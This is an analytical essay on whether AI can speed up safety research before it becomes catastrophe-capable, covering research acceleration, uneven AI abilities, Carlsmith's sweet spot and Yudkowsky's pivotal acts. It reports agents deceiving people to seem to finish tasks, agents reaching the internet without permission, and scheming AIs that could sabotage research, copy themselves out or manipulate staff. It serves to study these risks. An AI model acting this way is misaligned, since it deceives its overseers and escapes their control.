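AI could double the pace of progress without starting a runaway process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the conditions for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company's human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

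The loop they study runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from there to more productive research and still better algorithms. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort has to grow twice as fast as efficiency, the return is one half, and the product of the other two links must exceed 2 to make up for it.

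Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to keep progress from slowing when staff and chips are held fixed. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 percent a point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would raise productivity 2.4-fold, when about fourfold is needed. On these figures, Anthropic's progress would slow if it stopped adding staff and chips, even with AI helping.

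The 9 percent is a back-of-the-envelope figure based on the gains engineers report, so it has the weaknesses of self-reports. It also dates from September, before METR published its estimate of a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could be real but temporary. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half of the computation, and AI cuts the computation in the second stage to a tenth. The total falls to 55 percent, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI then eliminated the second stage's computation entirely, training would be only twice as efficient as it was originally, and progress would stall until AI also improved the first stage. Some improvements also have a low limit. For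 example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so temporary accelerations seem likely.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. It finds that a system can start amplifying its own improvements before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid progress can also happen without such amplification. Anthropic's doubling alone therefore doesn't show whether the company is above or below the point where improvement feeds on itself.

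### Working back from the doubling

Greenblatt's formulas can be used in reverse to calculate the labour factor that would explain an observed speed-up. The next table gives this factor for METR's central estimate and both ends of its plausible range. It assumes that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, so AI alone accounts for speed-ups of 1.24, 1.8 and 2.6.

| Rule | Labour factor if progress is 1.3 times as fast | If twice as fast | If 3 times as fast |
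|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 formula, 25 percent tax | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 2024 square root | 2.6 | 9.0 | 25 |
| 2026 formula, exponent 0.55 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 9.3 |

The table uses growth in benchmark scores as a stand-in for growth in effective compute, the quantity the formulas predict. This is accurate only if each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index.

On Greenblatt's main 2024 formula, AI at Anthropic looks slightly better than his 3x AI and well below his 10x AI. Anthropic's September finding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress also fits the 1.6 he gave for a 3x AI but not the 3.2 he gave for a 10x AI. Even at the top of METR's range, AI's own contribution is 2.6, which is below 3.2. Using Greenblatt's table to convert METR's 50 percent horizon of two days into a 3.2-fold speed-up therefore overestimated progress.

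This doesn't show which conversion was wrong. Under the square-root rule, a labour factor of 9 would produce the speed-up METR found, so his tenfold guess for labour could be nearly right. In that case, the error would be in the conversion from labour to progress. But the evidence for so high a factor comes mainly from staff polls, and Kwa's argument from merged code establishes only a factor above two, even if all its assumptions hold. The conversion from a 50 percent horizon to labour is therefore more likely to be the wrong one.

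Greenblatt's own guess is harder to refute, because he stated it on the t-AGI scale, where a two-day rating is much more demanding than a two-day horizon. Models may not yet have met the condition in his table. The 80 percent horizon fits the table much better. According to Metavert, METR put it at 3 to 4 hours for the best internal models of early 2026, close to the four hours Greenblatt gave for a 3x AI. His predicted speed-up of 1.6 for that level is also close to the recent estimates. But this match only weakly supports the conversion, because it depends on choosing a success rate after seeing the result.

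Slow adoption can explain only part of the shortfall. By August, according to Benzinga, Claude was already writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged, so the company was clearly using its models. But staff might still need time to reorganise their work around models that can do more than write code.

Greenblatt's more recent estimates may have been too low. Mowshowitz says that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That is consistent with Greenblatt's April labour factor of 1.55, which gives a speed-up of about 1.2 under the 2026 formula. METR's central estimate requires a labour factor of 4.2. Perhaps the labour factor nearly tripled within about six months, or METR's estimate is too high. AI could also be speeding up progress in ways that Greenblatt's measure leaves out, for example by mass-producing training exercises that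 no employee would have written. The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, though the redacted evidence might help.

The conversion from labour to overall progress remains largely untested. It depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one direct attempt to measure this at AI companies, which they describe as inconclusive. They also found no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI for research. Without such data, the same doubling can mean a labour factor of 4 or 9.

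Nobody has tested the conversions for TEDAI or for the superhuman coder and researcher of *AI 2027*, because no known model meets those definitions. Measuring abilities is also getting harder. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research and development have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and METR's time-horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours. Companies may be able to observe a larger speed-up without a good measure of the ability that produced it.

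For the plan of using AI to make its successors safe, the most important conversion is from capability to faster *safety* research, which none of these studies measures. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and much safety research is hard to specify. The doubling at Anthropic therefore shows that more capable models are arriving sooner, but not how much safety research has sped up.

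## Can one scale place both thresholds when AI abilities are uneven?

METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. With a single number, people can mark both thresholds on the same scale and see which comes first. But usefulness and danger probably depend on different abilities, and an AI can be far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others, a pattern called a jagged profile.

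The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had help from GPT-4. The experiment included 758 consultants, according to a summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). On a set of 18 creative and marketing tasks, those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. On a business case designed so that GPT-4 would fail, 84.5 percent of consultants without AI found the solution, compared with 60 and 70.6 percent in the two groups that used GPT-4.

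Dell'Acqua and colleagues stressed that AI can improve people's work on one task and worsen it on another that looks about equally difficult. They studied GPT-4, which is long out of date, but people still can't tell how well an AI will do a task from how hard the task seems to them. The paper's term "jagged frontier" now usually describes the unevenness of the AI's own abilities.

### How uneven AI is

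In July 2025 METR extended its time horizon measurements beyond software to computer use, mathematics contests, scientific questions, questions about videos, autonomous driving and simulated robotics. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that horizons in one field were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate. At that ratio, an AI that can do two-hour software tasks can do only one- to three-minute tasks in the weaker field.

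If horizons in both fields double every four months, a factor of 40 to 100 (5.3 to 6.6 doublings) puts the weaker field about two years behind. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and at that rate a thousandfold difference would be a lag of more than three years. The comparison did not include stealth or research judgement, so it doesn't show whether the abilities needed for usefulness are ahead of those needed for danger.

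In some fields, task length is a poor guide to what AI can do. *Where's my ten minute AGI* noted that the best systems at the time scored a little over 40 percent on computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, although AI could already find information quickly in texts that most people would need days to read. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on longer computer tasks. Agents took more steps on tasks that people found harder, but their success rates didn't follow human working time as closely as they do on METR's software tasks. Many tasks that people found easy were still hard for agents, because the agents had to perceive what was on the screen and interact with it.

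In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to measure an AI's whole profile of abilities. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapted psychologists' tests for each, and made each ability worth up to 10 points. An AI that scored 100 would match a well-educated adult in all ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
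| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three abilities didn't improve at all. Neither model could learn something new and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website. Adam Khoja, one of those colleagues, wrote the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) with Laura Hiscott. In a note on the essay, he gives a 50 percent chance that an AI will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

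These scores can't place either threshold, because they compare AI with an educated adult rather than a top expert. Planning is worth only one point, and understanding what other people believe is worth two. GPT-5 got full marks for both, yet METR found in early 2026 that newer agents were still poor at modelling adversaries.

A weakness can also disappear quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar games that require planning and adaptation. The best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up in September. It scored 99.9 percent on a set-up that used OpenAI's methods for managing the information the model has in front of it, so a model's measured weakness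 can depend partly on its tools.

### Two AIs with the same average

An invented example shows why this unevenness matters for the thresholds. Suppose that only coding, research judgement and strategy against opponents matter, each scored as a percentage of a top human's level. An AI is useful for safety research if it scores at least 90 in coding and 60 in judgement, and dangerous if it scores at least 80 in coding and 70 in strategy.

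| Coding | Judgement | Strategy | Average | Useful? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 65 | 40 | 66.7 | Yes | No |
| 85 | 40 | 75 | 66.7 | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the averages would think these two AIs were equally capable, although one could help with safety research and the other could only do harm. If no score can exceed 100, any average from 50 to about 93 could belong to either a dangerous AI or a harmless one.

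Which threshold an AI reaches first depends on which of its abilities improve first. Suppose an AI starts at 80 in coding and 40 in both judgement and strategy. It gains eight points a month, two in coding and six split between judgement and strategy.

| Monthly gain in judgement | Monthly gain in strategy | Useful from | Dangerous from | At least 100 in everything from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Month 5 | Month 15 | Month 30 |
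| 2 | 4 | Month 10 | Month 8 | Month 30 |

If judgement improves faster than strategy, the AI becomes useful ten months before it becomes dangerous, but if strategy improves faster, it becomes dangerous two months before it becomes useful. The average rises at the same rate in both cases, so a chart of it would not show which comes first.

A milestone that requires every ability has the same problem. One such milestone, TEDAI, requires an AI to beat top experts at virtually all remote work, so the AI's weakest ability determines when it is reached. In the example, the AI first scores at least 100 in every ability in month 30. It has already passed both thresholds by then, and the date is the same whichever it passed first. Its coding score has reached 140 by that month, so an AI that only just meets such a definition could be far better than human experts at most of what it does.

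The definition of AGI used by Hendrycks and colleagues is also strict about weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a jagged system fails it because it requires parity with the educated adult across the full profile. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can attack critical infrastructure, AI that can sustain and defend itself, and AI that can do all of AI research. They don't say which of these will come first.

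### The case for one number

Real abilities might not separate like this. If judgement and strategy each gained three points a month in the example, the AI would become useful in month 7, at an average of 72, and dangerous in month 10, at an average of 80. If every AI developed that way, both thresholds would have a fixed place on the scale, and people would only need to measure the average.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in the same order.

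The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to put all models on one scale. Epoch AI estimates the relative difficulty of 41 benchmarks by comparing the results of models that have taken more than one of them. Models get a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even if the newer one gets nearly everything right on the older one's tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI's analysis of an earlier set of 39 benchmarks, finds that a model's index score predicts its actual benchmark scores very well. Such an index takes few resources to produce and is probably good enough for early warning that AI is becoming more capable in general.

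A single scale is less suitable for locating thresholds, because part of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones, and models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives this as one reason why some correlations are high even on tests where current models differ, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Such correlations are least informative about the newest models, which are the ones developers and governments mostly have to judge.

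A high correlation between two abilities also doesn't mean that they are at the same level. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities. Models' coding and strategy abilities could improve together for years while strategy stayed far below human level. METR compared fields and found this pattern, with horizons growing at similar rates from very different starting points.

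Comparing models with people is harder still, and many thresholds refer to human experts. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to put several levels of human performance on the same scale as the models. It calls a single axis for humans and AI "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty rating fits both. It also describes a later attempt with four axes.

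Distances on the index are also hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If the two thresholds were ten points apart on the index, that alone wouldn't show whether the gap in capability was large.

### Why abilities may come apart

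The common factor in past scores probably arose because developers improved models largely by training bigger ones on more data, which helped with nearly everything. They now also train models on particular skills, rewarding them for success on tasks that a program can check. Wei's "verifier's rule", which *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, holds that a task is easier to train AI on when its results are easier to verify. If that is right, AI should improve faster at coding than at research judgement or strategy against opponents, which are both hard to check.

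There are already hints that developers' choices affect the profile. After Epoch AI removed the common factor from its benchmark data, it named the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. This pattern is small compared with the common factor, but the data may not include the abilities that matter most for danger. An index can combine only existing benchmarks, and stealth is much harder to test than mathematics. Strong correlations among the benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about abilities that none of them measure.

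In the invented example, the order of the thresholds depended on whether judgement or strategy improved faster, and the evidence on real models doesn't show which will. Kirgis and colleagues' agents showed poor research judgement, and METR's spring assessment found weak strategy and stealth. The AI Futures Project treats research taste as a skill that may lag behind coding. Companies that want to automate their research have a strong reason to train judgement and no comparable reason to train agents to hide from investigators. But an AI could learn strategy from work such as negotiating or defending a network, and the two skills may overlap because both involve making decisions on incomplete evidence. Which threshold comes first therefore depends partly on what developers choose to train, and past correlations can't predict that.

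### Other ways to locate the thresholds

One response to uneven abilities is to keep a single score but penalise imbalance. Ordinary averages reward strengths that may be irrelevant. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of an AI that earns nine points for speed although it can't store any new memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead combines the *n* ability scores *s* with a formula that can give extra weight to the weak ones:

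score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* at 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* penalise weak abilities more, and as *p* falls without limit the result approaches the lowest single score. At *p* = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. He then averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By his count, GPT-5's score drops from 58 percent on the ordinary average to 24 percent, and GPT-4's drops from 27 to 7.

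These lower figures depend partly on an arbitrary choice of minimum score. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent, but a minimum score of 1 percent would give it about 39 percent.

Penalising imbalance doesn't solve the threshold problem either. In the invented example, the useful AI has a geometric mean of 62.7 and the dangerous one 63.4, and each has a lowest score of 40. The formula can show that an AI has a serious weakness, but not whether that weakness makes it less useful or less dangerous.

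Setting a separate threshold for each ability avoids this problem, and the companies' frameworks already do this to some extent. OpenAI could place Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity without deciding how capable the model was overall. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting an AI's full ability profile alongside its total score, because the total can hide a critical weakness.

But evaluators then need many more tests and a theory of how abilities combine. In the example, an alarm set at 80 in coding would go off for both AIs, although only one is dangerous. An alarm that required both 80 in coding and 70 in strategy would go off only for the dangerous one, but this works only because the example has a single route to danger. Ten abilities can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Evaluators can't set a threshold for each combination, so they have to guess which ones matter,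 and could miss a dangerous one.

Testing only the limiting ability, the one that still prevents an AI from crossing a threshold, takes less effort than testing every ability. METR's spring assessment suggests that strategy and stealth were the limiting abilities for a robust rogue deployment. Research judgement now seems to be the limiting ability for usefulness.

AI can sometimes work around a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions," in which models compensate for poor long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in their context window, and for unreliable recall by searching for the answer. They expect the memory workaround to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A better workaround could still let an AI cross a threshold before it passes a test of the ability thought to be necessary.

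Watching only the limiting ability may also give little warning. Fourati points out that a score based on the weakest ability doesn't change until that ability improves, whatever happens to the others. If that ability then improves as fast as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did, developers may have only a few months to react.

Evaluators can also test the whole job, as Kirgis and colleagues did for research. Such a test requires each ability as much as the job does, but takes so much work that evaluators can run only a few.

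It is harder to test an AI on the whole task when measuring danger than when measuring usefulness, because nobody can let an AI try to take over a real company to see whether it succeeds. Evaluators have to simulate the task or test parts of it separately, and an AI that fails in a simulation might still succeed against less careful people. Developers will therefore probably have to infer from narrower tests whether an AI could cause a catastrophe, though they can test directly whether it is useful.

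## Is there a range in which AI is useful but not yet catastrophe-capable?

The plan to use AI to make its successors safe requires an AI that can do the work but can't cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks developers have a real chance of getting one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that any AI strong enough to end the danger would also be strong enough to kill everyone.

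Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they set different standards. Carlsmith counts AI as useful if it greatly helps people make AI safe, and he allows for safeguards that help prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky asks whether AI could permanently end the danger while still being too weak to do harm, even without safeguards.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith's April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, uses a simple model. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built, and its "safety range" is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. In this model, the developer has to keep the frontier within the safety range all the way up to superintelligence.

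AI can raise both the frontier of AI capability and the level of capability that people can handle safely. It raises the frontier by helping with AI research, which gives the developer better AI to do more research. It raises the level people can handle safely by helping with alignment, risk assessment or agreements between rival developers. This second process has to keep pace with the first or slow it down.

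In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, he named the range in which this help is possible a "sweet spot". AI labour there does a great deal for safety, and people's safeguards still prevent AI from taking over. Carlsmith later spelled out what this would require in the hardest case, where the AI doing the alignment research is scheming against its developers. They would need to:

- check the research well enough to know that it is as good as a top expert's and that the AI has not sabotaged it;
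- get the AI to do its best work even if it would rather hold back;
- close off its other dangerous options, such as copying itself out of the company or manipulating the staff.

The research also must not give the AI a new way to do catastrophic harm. These conditions depend on both the developer's precautions and the AI's abilities, so better monitoring can raise the upper limit of the range without any change in the AI.

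Carlsmith has serious doubts about working with schemers and thinks the prospect should scare people. He thinks a developer heading that way should first look for another plan, such as holding back capability. If it goes ahead, it should use the schemers only until it has enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more hopeful about getting experimental research from them than conceptual research, because people can check experiments even when they don't trust whoever ran them.

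He thinks the problem may not arise. In 2025 he considered it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and AI that reached expert level soon might be built in much the same way. Alignment research may not require AI with long-term goals of its own, since developers can divide the work into limited tasks. But he reports a view he calls "if science then scheming", according to which any AI that does serious science as well as top humans would scheme by default. If that is true, AI could be both expert and trustworthy only with special safeguards. Evidence from the models of 2026 can't settle this, because they don't yet do open-ended research at that level.

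### Pivotal acts

In discussions of alignment, a pivotal act is an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is strict so that people can't count every helpful project as pivotal. A machine that proved new theorems might help alignment researchers by advancing mathematics, but it would be one contribution among many, and the danger would remain.

Yudkowsky applies the idea to AI in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first published in 2022. The act he has in mind must prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He does not recommend this, and uses it as a slightly exaggerated measure of how much power the real act would take. The edition on MIRI's website replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" but keeps the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

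1. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well, and weaker and weaker groups will follow.
2. Sooner or later one of them will do it, unless something stops them all.
3. People can't stop them all unaided, and no weak AI would change that.
4. An AI powerful enough to stop them all could also kill everyone if it had the wrong goals.

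Therefore no AI can both end the danger and be "passively safe", meaning too weak to do great harm whatever its goals. Yudkowsky compares a system capable of a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while people maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

He supports the fourth premise by arguing that abilities generalise. Nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the same skill covers both. Similarly, an AI that could find and destroy chips all over the world, against their owners' wishes, could do many other things to people who opposed it. This is convincing for an act as violent as burning chips, but less so for acts that work through persuasion or agreement, where the AI needn't be able to overpower anybody.

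Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not rule out Carlsmith's sweet spot, because his AI doesn't have to be passively safe. It could be capable of killing everyone if it were free to act, while monitoring and restricted access prevent it from doing so. Yudkowsky accepts that people would have to operate a similar pivotal AI, one able to kill everybody but successfully designed not to. He doubts they can, because they would have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", where failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

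Yudkowsky's examples of where that level begins vary a good deal. One is an AI that can build microscopic machines out of proteins it has ordered online, while another only has to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got onto the internet without permission, though there is no report that they built a successor. The second example is much closer to present AI than the first, and it doesn't require an AI that could burn all the world's chips. On Yudkowsky's account, then, AI may become dangerous well before it becomes useful in his sense.

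### Whether smaller contributions can add up

The third premise excludes AI that helps in many limited ways, none of them decisive. Yudkowsky's main reason is that restricting one developer's AI to safe tasks doesn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He argues that passive safety isn't enough, since even a sponge has it.

This is true of each limited task on its own, but several together might succeed. Suppose ten measures each cut the remaining chance of catastrophe by a fifth. Together they would leave 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, of the original risk. This holds only if the measures fail independently. If a single superhuman AI could defeat all ten in the same way, they might reduce the risk little more than one measure would, and Yudkowsky expects this kind of opponent.

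*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the political version of this reply. It accepts that humanity may need to change course drastically but denies that one actor should bring this about. Its example is a defence against rogue AI that uses devices to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. One institution could impose the whole system, which would be a pivotal act. But several states and companies could also design, build and install separate parts of it, which the essay calls a pivotal process. No participant would then need an AI capable of overpowering the rest.

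The essay also warns that merely planning a pivotal act is dangerous. A company that intended to burn its rivals' chips would frighten them into racing to act first. It would have to hire people willing to ignore property law and national borders, and its managers might reasonably fear that those people would one day turn the AI on the company. The essay argues that a shared process is safer and more practical to aim for, though it doesn't claim that one will work.

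A commenter who defends pivotal acts replies that the essay confuses making a project less likely to cause a disaster with making a disaster less likely overall. If extra steps slow a cautious project down, a careless rival may cause the disaster instead. The commenter expects AI to destroy the world within a few years of the first general system unless some decisive act or process comes first, and expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without the extra steps. On those assumptions, broad coordination could take too long. The commenter would still choose a process over an act if it looked more likely to succeed.

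In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano also doubts that a pivotal act by an aligned AI is the only way to prevent dangerous AI. He thinks Yudkowsky, in stressing the "first critical try", understates how much people can learn from earlier tries that aren't critical. In Christiano's alternative, trustworthy AI would run factories, write software, improve alignment methods and help companies negotiate and enforce agreements, all well enough that most of humanity could compete with a smaller group using untrustworthy AI. The benefit would come from widespread use of such AI, so no single task would have to be beyond human ability.

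Christiano holds this view even though he expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a meaningful risk to human existence every year. He also sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even with such a consensus.

Yudkowsky's explanation of why people can't end the danger today makes the premise look weaker. He says they face opponents who don't want to be stopped and who are about as capable as they are. An AI could help overcome this conflict of aims by being stronger than the opponents, but also by producing evidence that changes their minds or by making it easier to verify that everyone is keeping an agreement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, two governments delay superintelligence for ten years without a pivotal AI. Yudkowsky argues, however, that delay only postpones the deadline unless progress in both chips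 and software stops worldwide.

His remaining evidence for the premise is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. This is a reason to doubt that an easy one exists, but it is only weak evidence about combinations of measures, which are harder to search through. His critics have described combinations that might be enough, but they haven't shown that any particular one would be. So neither the premise nor its denial has been proven.

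Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the wider case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", discusses whether people can direct AI to solve the problem, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's central thesis is unproven, partly because nobody can settle what will happen in the period before the first superhuman AI exists. Any useful range would fall in that period. Another reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, considers an AI takeover plausible but rejects the probability of more than 98 percent that it attributes to Yudkowsky.

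### Climbing through the range

People who think AI can be useful before it is capable of catastrophe would use each generation of AI to make a somewhat stronger one safe, then use the stronger one for harder problems.

*The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, depends heavily on there being such a range. Bowman divides the future into three chapters. In the second, AI can replace people in any job they do remotely. He thinks developers must fully solve the core problems of alignment, or some nearly equivalent problem, by the end of this chapter. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and events move too fast for people to recover from major errors. If adequate safeguards exist by then, he writes, it is probably only because AI greatly accelerated safety research in the second chapter. Bowman also assumes that danger rises with capability in a fairly predictable way, which may not hold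 if AI's abilities are uneven.

Using each generation of safe AI to help make the next one safe can stall if the gains shrink. Suppose developers can make AI safe up to level 10 on some scale, and with that AI's help they raise the limit by 2. If every later generation also adds 2, they reach level 20 after five steps. If each adds only half as much as the one before, they never get past 14. So even if AI is very useful at the bottom of the range, developers may not be able to safely reach the level they need at the top.

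Yudkowsky says the later steps might be harder because some problems may appear only in AI that is already dangerous, so researchers could not observe them in weaker models. His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned and deceive its developers. If that problem appears about midway through the sequence, about half of the problems of superintelligence will appear after it. He allows that people might predict the later problems and deliberately produce them in weaker AI, but he thinks this would be hard.

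The evidence since 2022 is mixed on this point. METR found in 2026 that agents routinely deceive people to appear to have finished hard tasks, so some kind of deception appears early enough to study, which helps. But cheating on a task is much less ambitious than sustained deception to seem trustworthy, and a method that stops the cheating may do nothing to prevent sustained deception.

Capability research could also benefit from AI sooner than alignment does. Lermen argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that it will, and that people will lose the ability to oversee automated research as it grows. Carlsmith expects companies to want to automate physics and biology, which are hard to evaluate in some of the same ways as alignment, and thinks the methods they develop could also work for alignment. But he warns that if companies automate AI research first, frontier capabilities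 may advance rapidly before they turn to the other sciences.

Success at the lower end may then come too late to help. Carlsmith also mentions the bleaker possibility that no amount of research at the level of top humans would be enough. The remaining options would be never to build superintelligence, or to get better researchers another way, such as by running detailed simulations of human brains.

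### How wide the range is, and how long it lasts

A wide range of capability can still take little time to cross. In his 2023 model of AI takeoff, Tom Davidson treated the width of the range and the time needed to cross it separately. He measured the width as the ratio of the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people do, including research, to that needed to train one that can do 20 percent of them. He estimated the crossing time by dividing this gap by the growth rate of effective compute, which rises during the crossing because the AI is already doing part of the research.

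Davidson's model predates today's AI agents, and its end points are not the thresholds for usefulness and catastrophe. An AI that does 20 percent of cognitive tasks might be of little use to alignment researchers, and one that does less than 100 percent might still be able to cause a catastrophe. But the same division works for any two thresholds if we can express the distance between them in effective compute.

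Suppose, for example, that the upper threshold takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lower one. In the example Anthropic gives in its policy, effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold a year. The crossing would then take

log(10,000) / log(9) = 4.2 years

If AI speeds up overall progress by a constant factor, the time it takes to cross this range shrinks by the same factor. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by autumn 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures for *AI 2027* imply a factor of 13 for a superhuman AI researcher.

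| Pace of overall progress | Time to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.2 years |
| Twice as fast | 2.1 years |
| 13 times as fast | 3.9 months |

The gap in capability is the same in every row. Two people could agree exactly on both thresholds and still disagree about whether there will be two years or four months to use AI that falls between the thresholds.

Progress would more likely speed up across the gap than stay at a constant pace. If it is twice as fast for the first half of the gap (measured in doublings of effective compute) and 13 times as fast for the second, crossing the gap takes about 14.5 months. The first half takes 12.6 of those months, so developers would spend most of the time with the weaker AI in the range and under two months with the AI best able to help them. The AI Futures Model shows a similar pattern in the simulations where progress keeps accelerating.

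What matters for safety is how much work people and AI get done in that time. If AI speeds up safety research as well as progress, the amount of safety work, in years at the ordinary rate, is

ordinary crossing time × (safety speed-up / progress speed-up)

If AI progress doubles in speed and safety research becomes 1.5 times as fast, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes long enough for the equivalent of 3.1 years of safety work at the ordinary pace. If AI progress becomes 13 times as fast and safety research 3 times as fast, the equivalent is just under one year. Crossing the gap sooner would not reduce the amount of safety work done if safety research sped up as much as AI progress. However, Carlsmith's plan also needs time for legislatures to act and companies to negotiate with one another, and these would not happen 13 times as fast just because AI progress did.

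### An explosion in software alone

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the scenario in which AI would cross this range fastest. In a software intelligence explosion, AI that has fully automated AI research improves the software of its successors, which improve it again, and progress keeps accelerating even though the company has no more chips. "Software" here includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Forethought thinks that if this happens, the first AI able to automate the research could lead to dramatically more advanced AI within months.

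Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. Forethought checked this against past data. Studies of language models suggested that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every 8 months. The cost of running one halved about every 4 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. As a compromise, Forethought assumed that efficiency doubled every 6 months, and judged that it had probably grown faster than research effort. For example, if the number of researchers had doubled every year, efficiency would have doubled twice for each doubling of effort.

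This method probably makes an explosion look easier than it is. Researchers' computing power for experiments grew over the same years, so some of the gains may be due to chips rather than people. A 2026 estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that Anthropic's progress would slow if it stopped adding staff and chips, which is evidence against an explosion. But their figures describe AI that assists researchers, while Forethought's question is about AI that replaces them.

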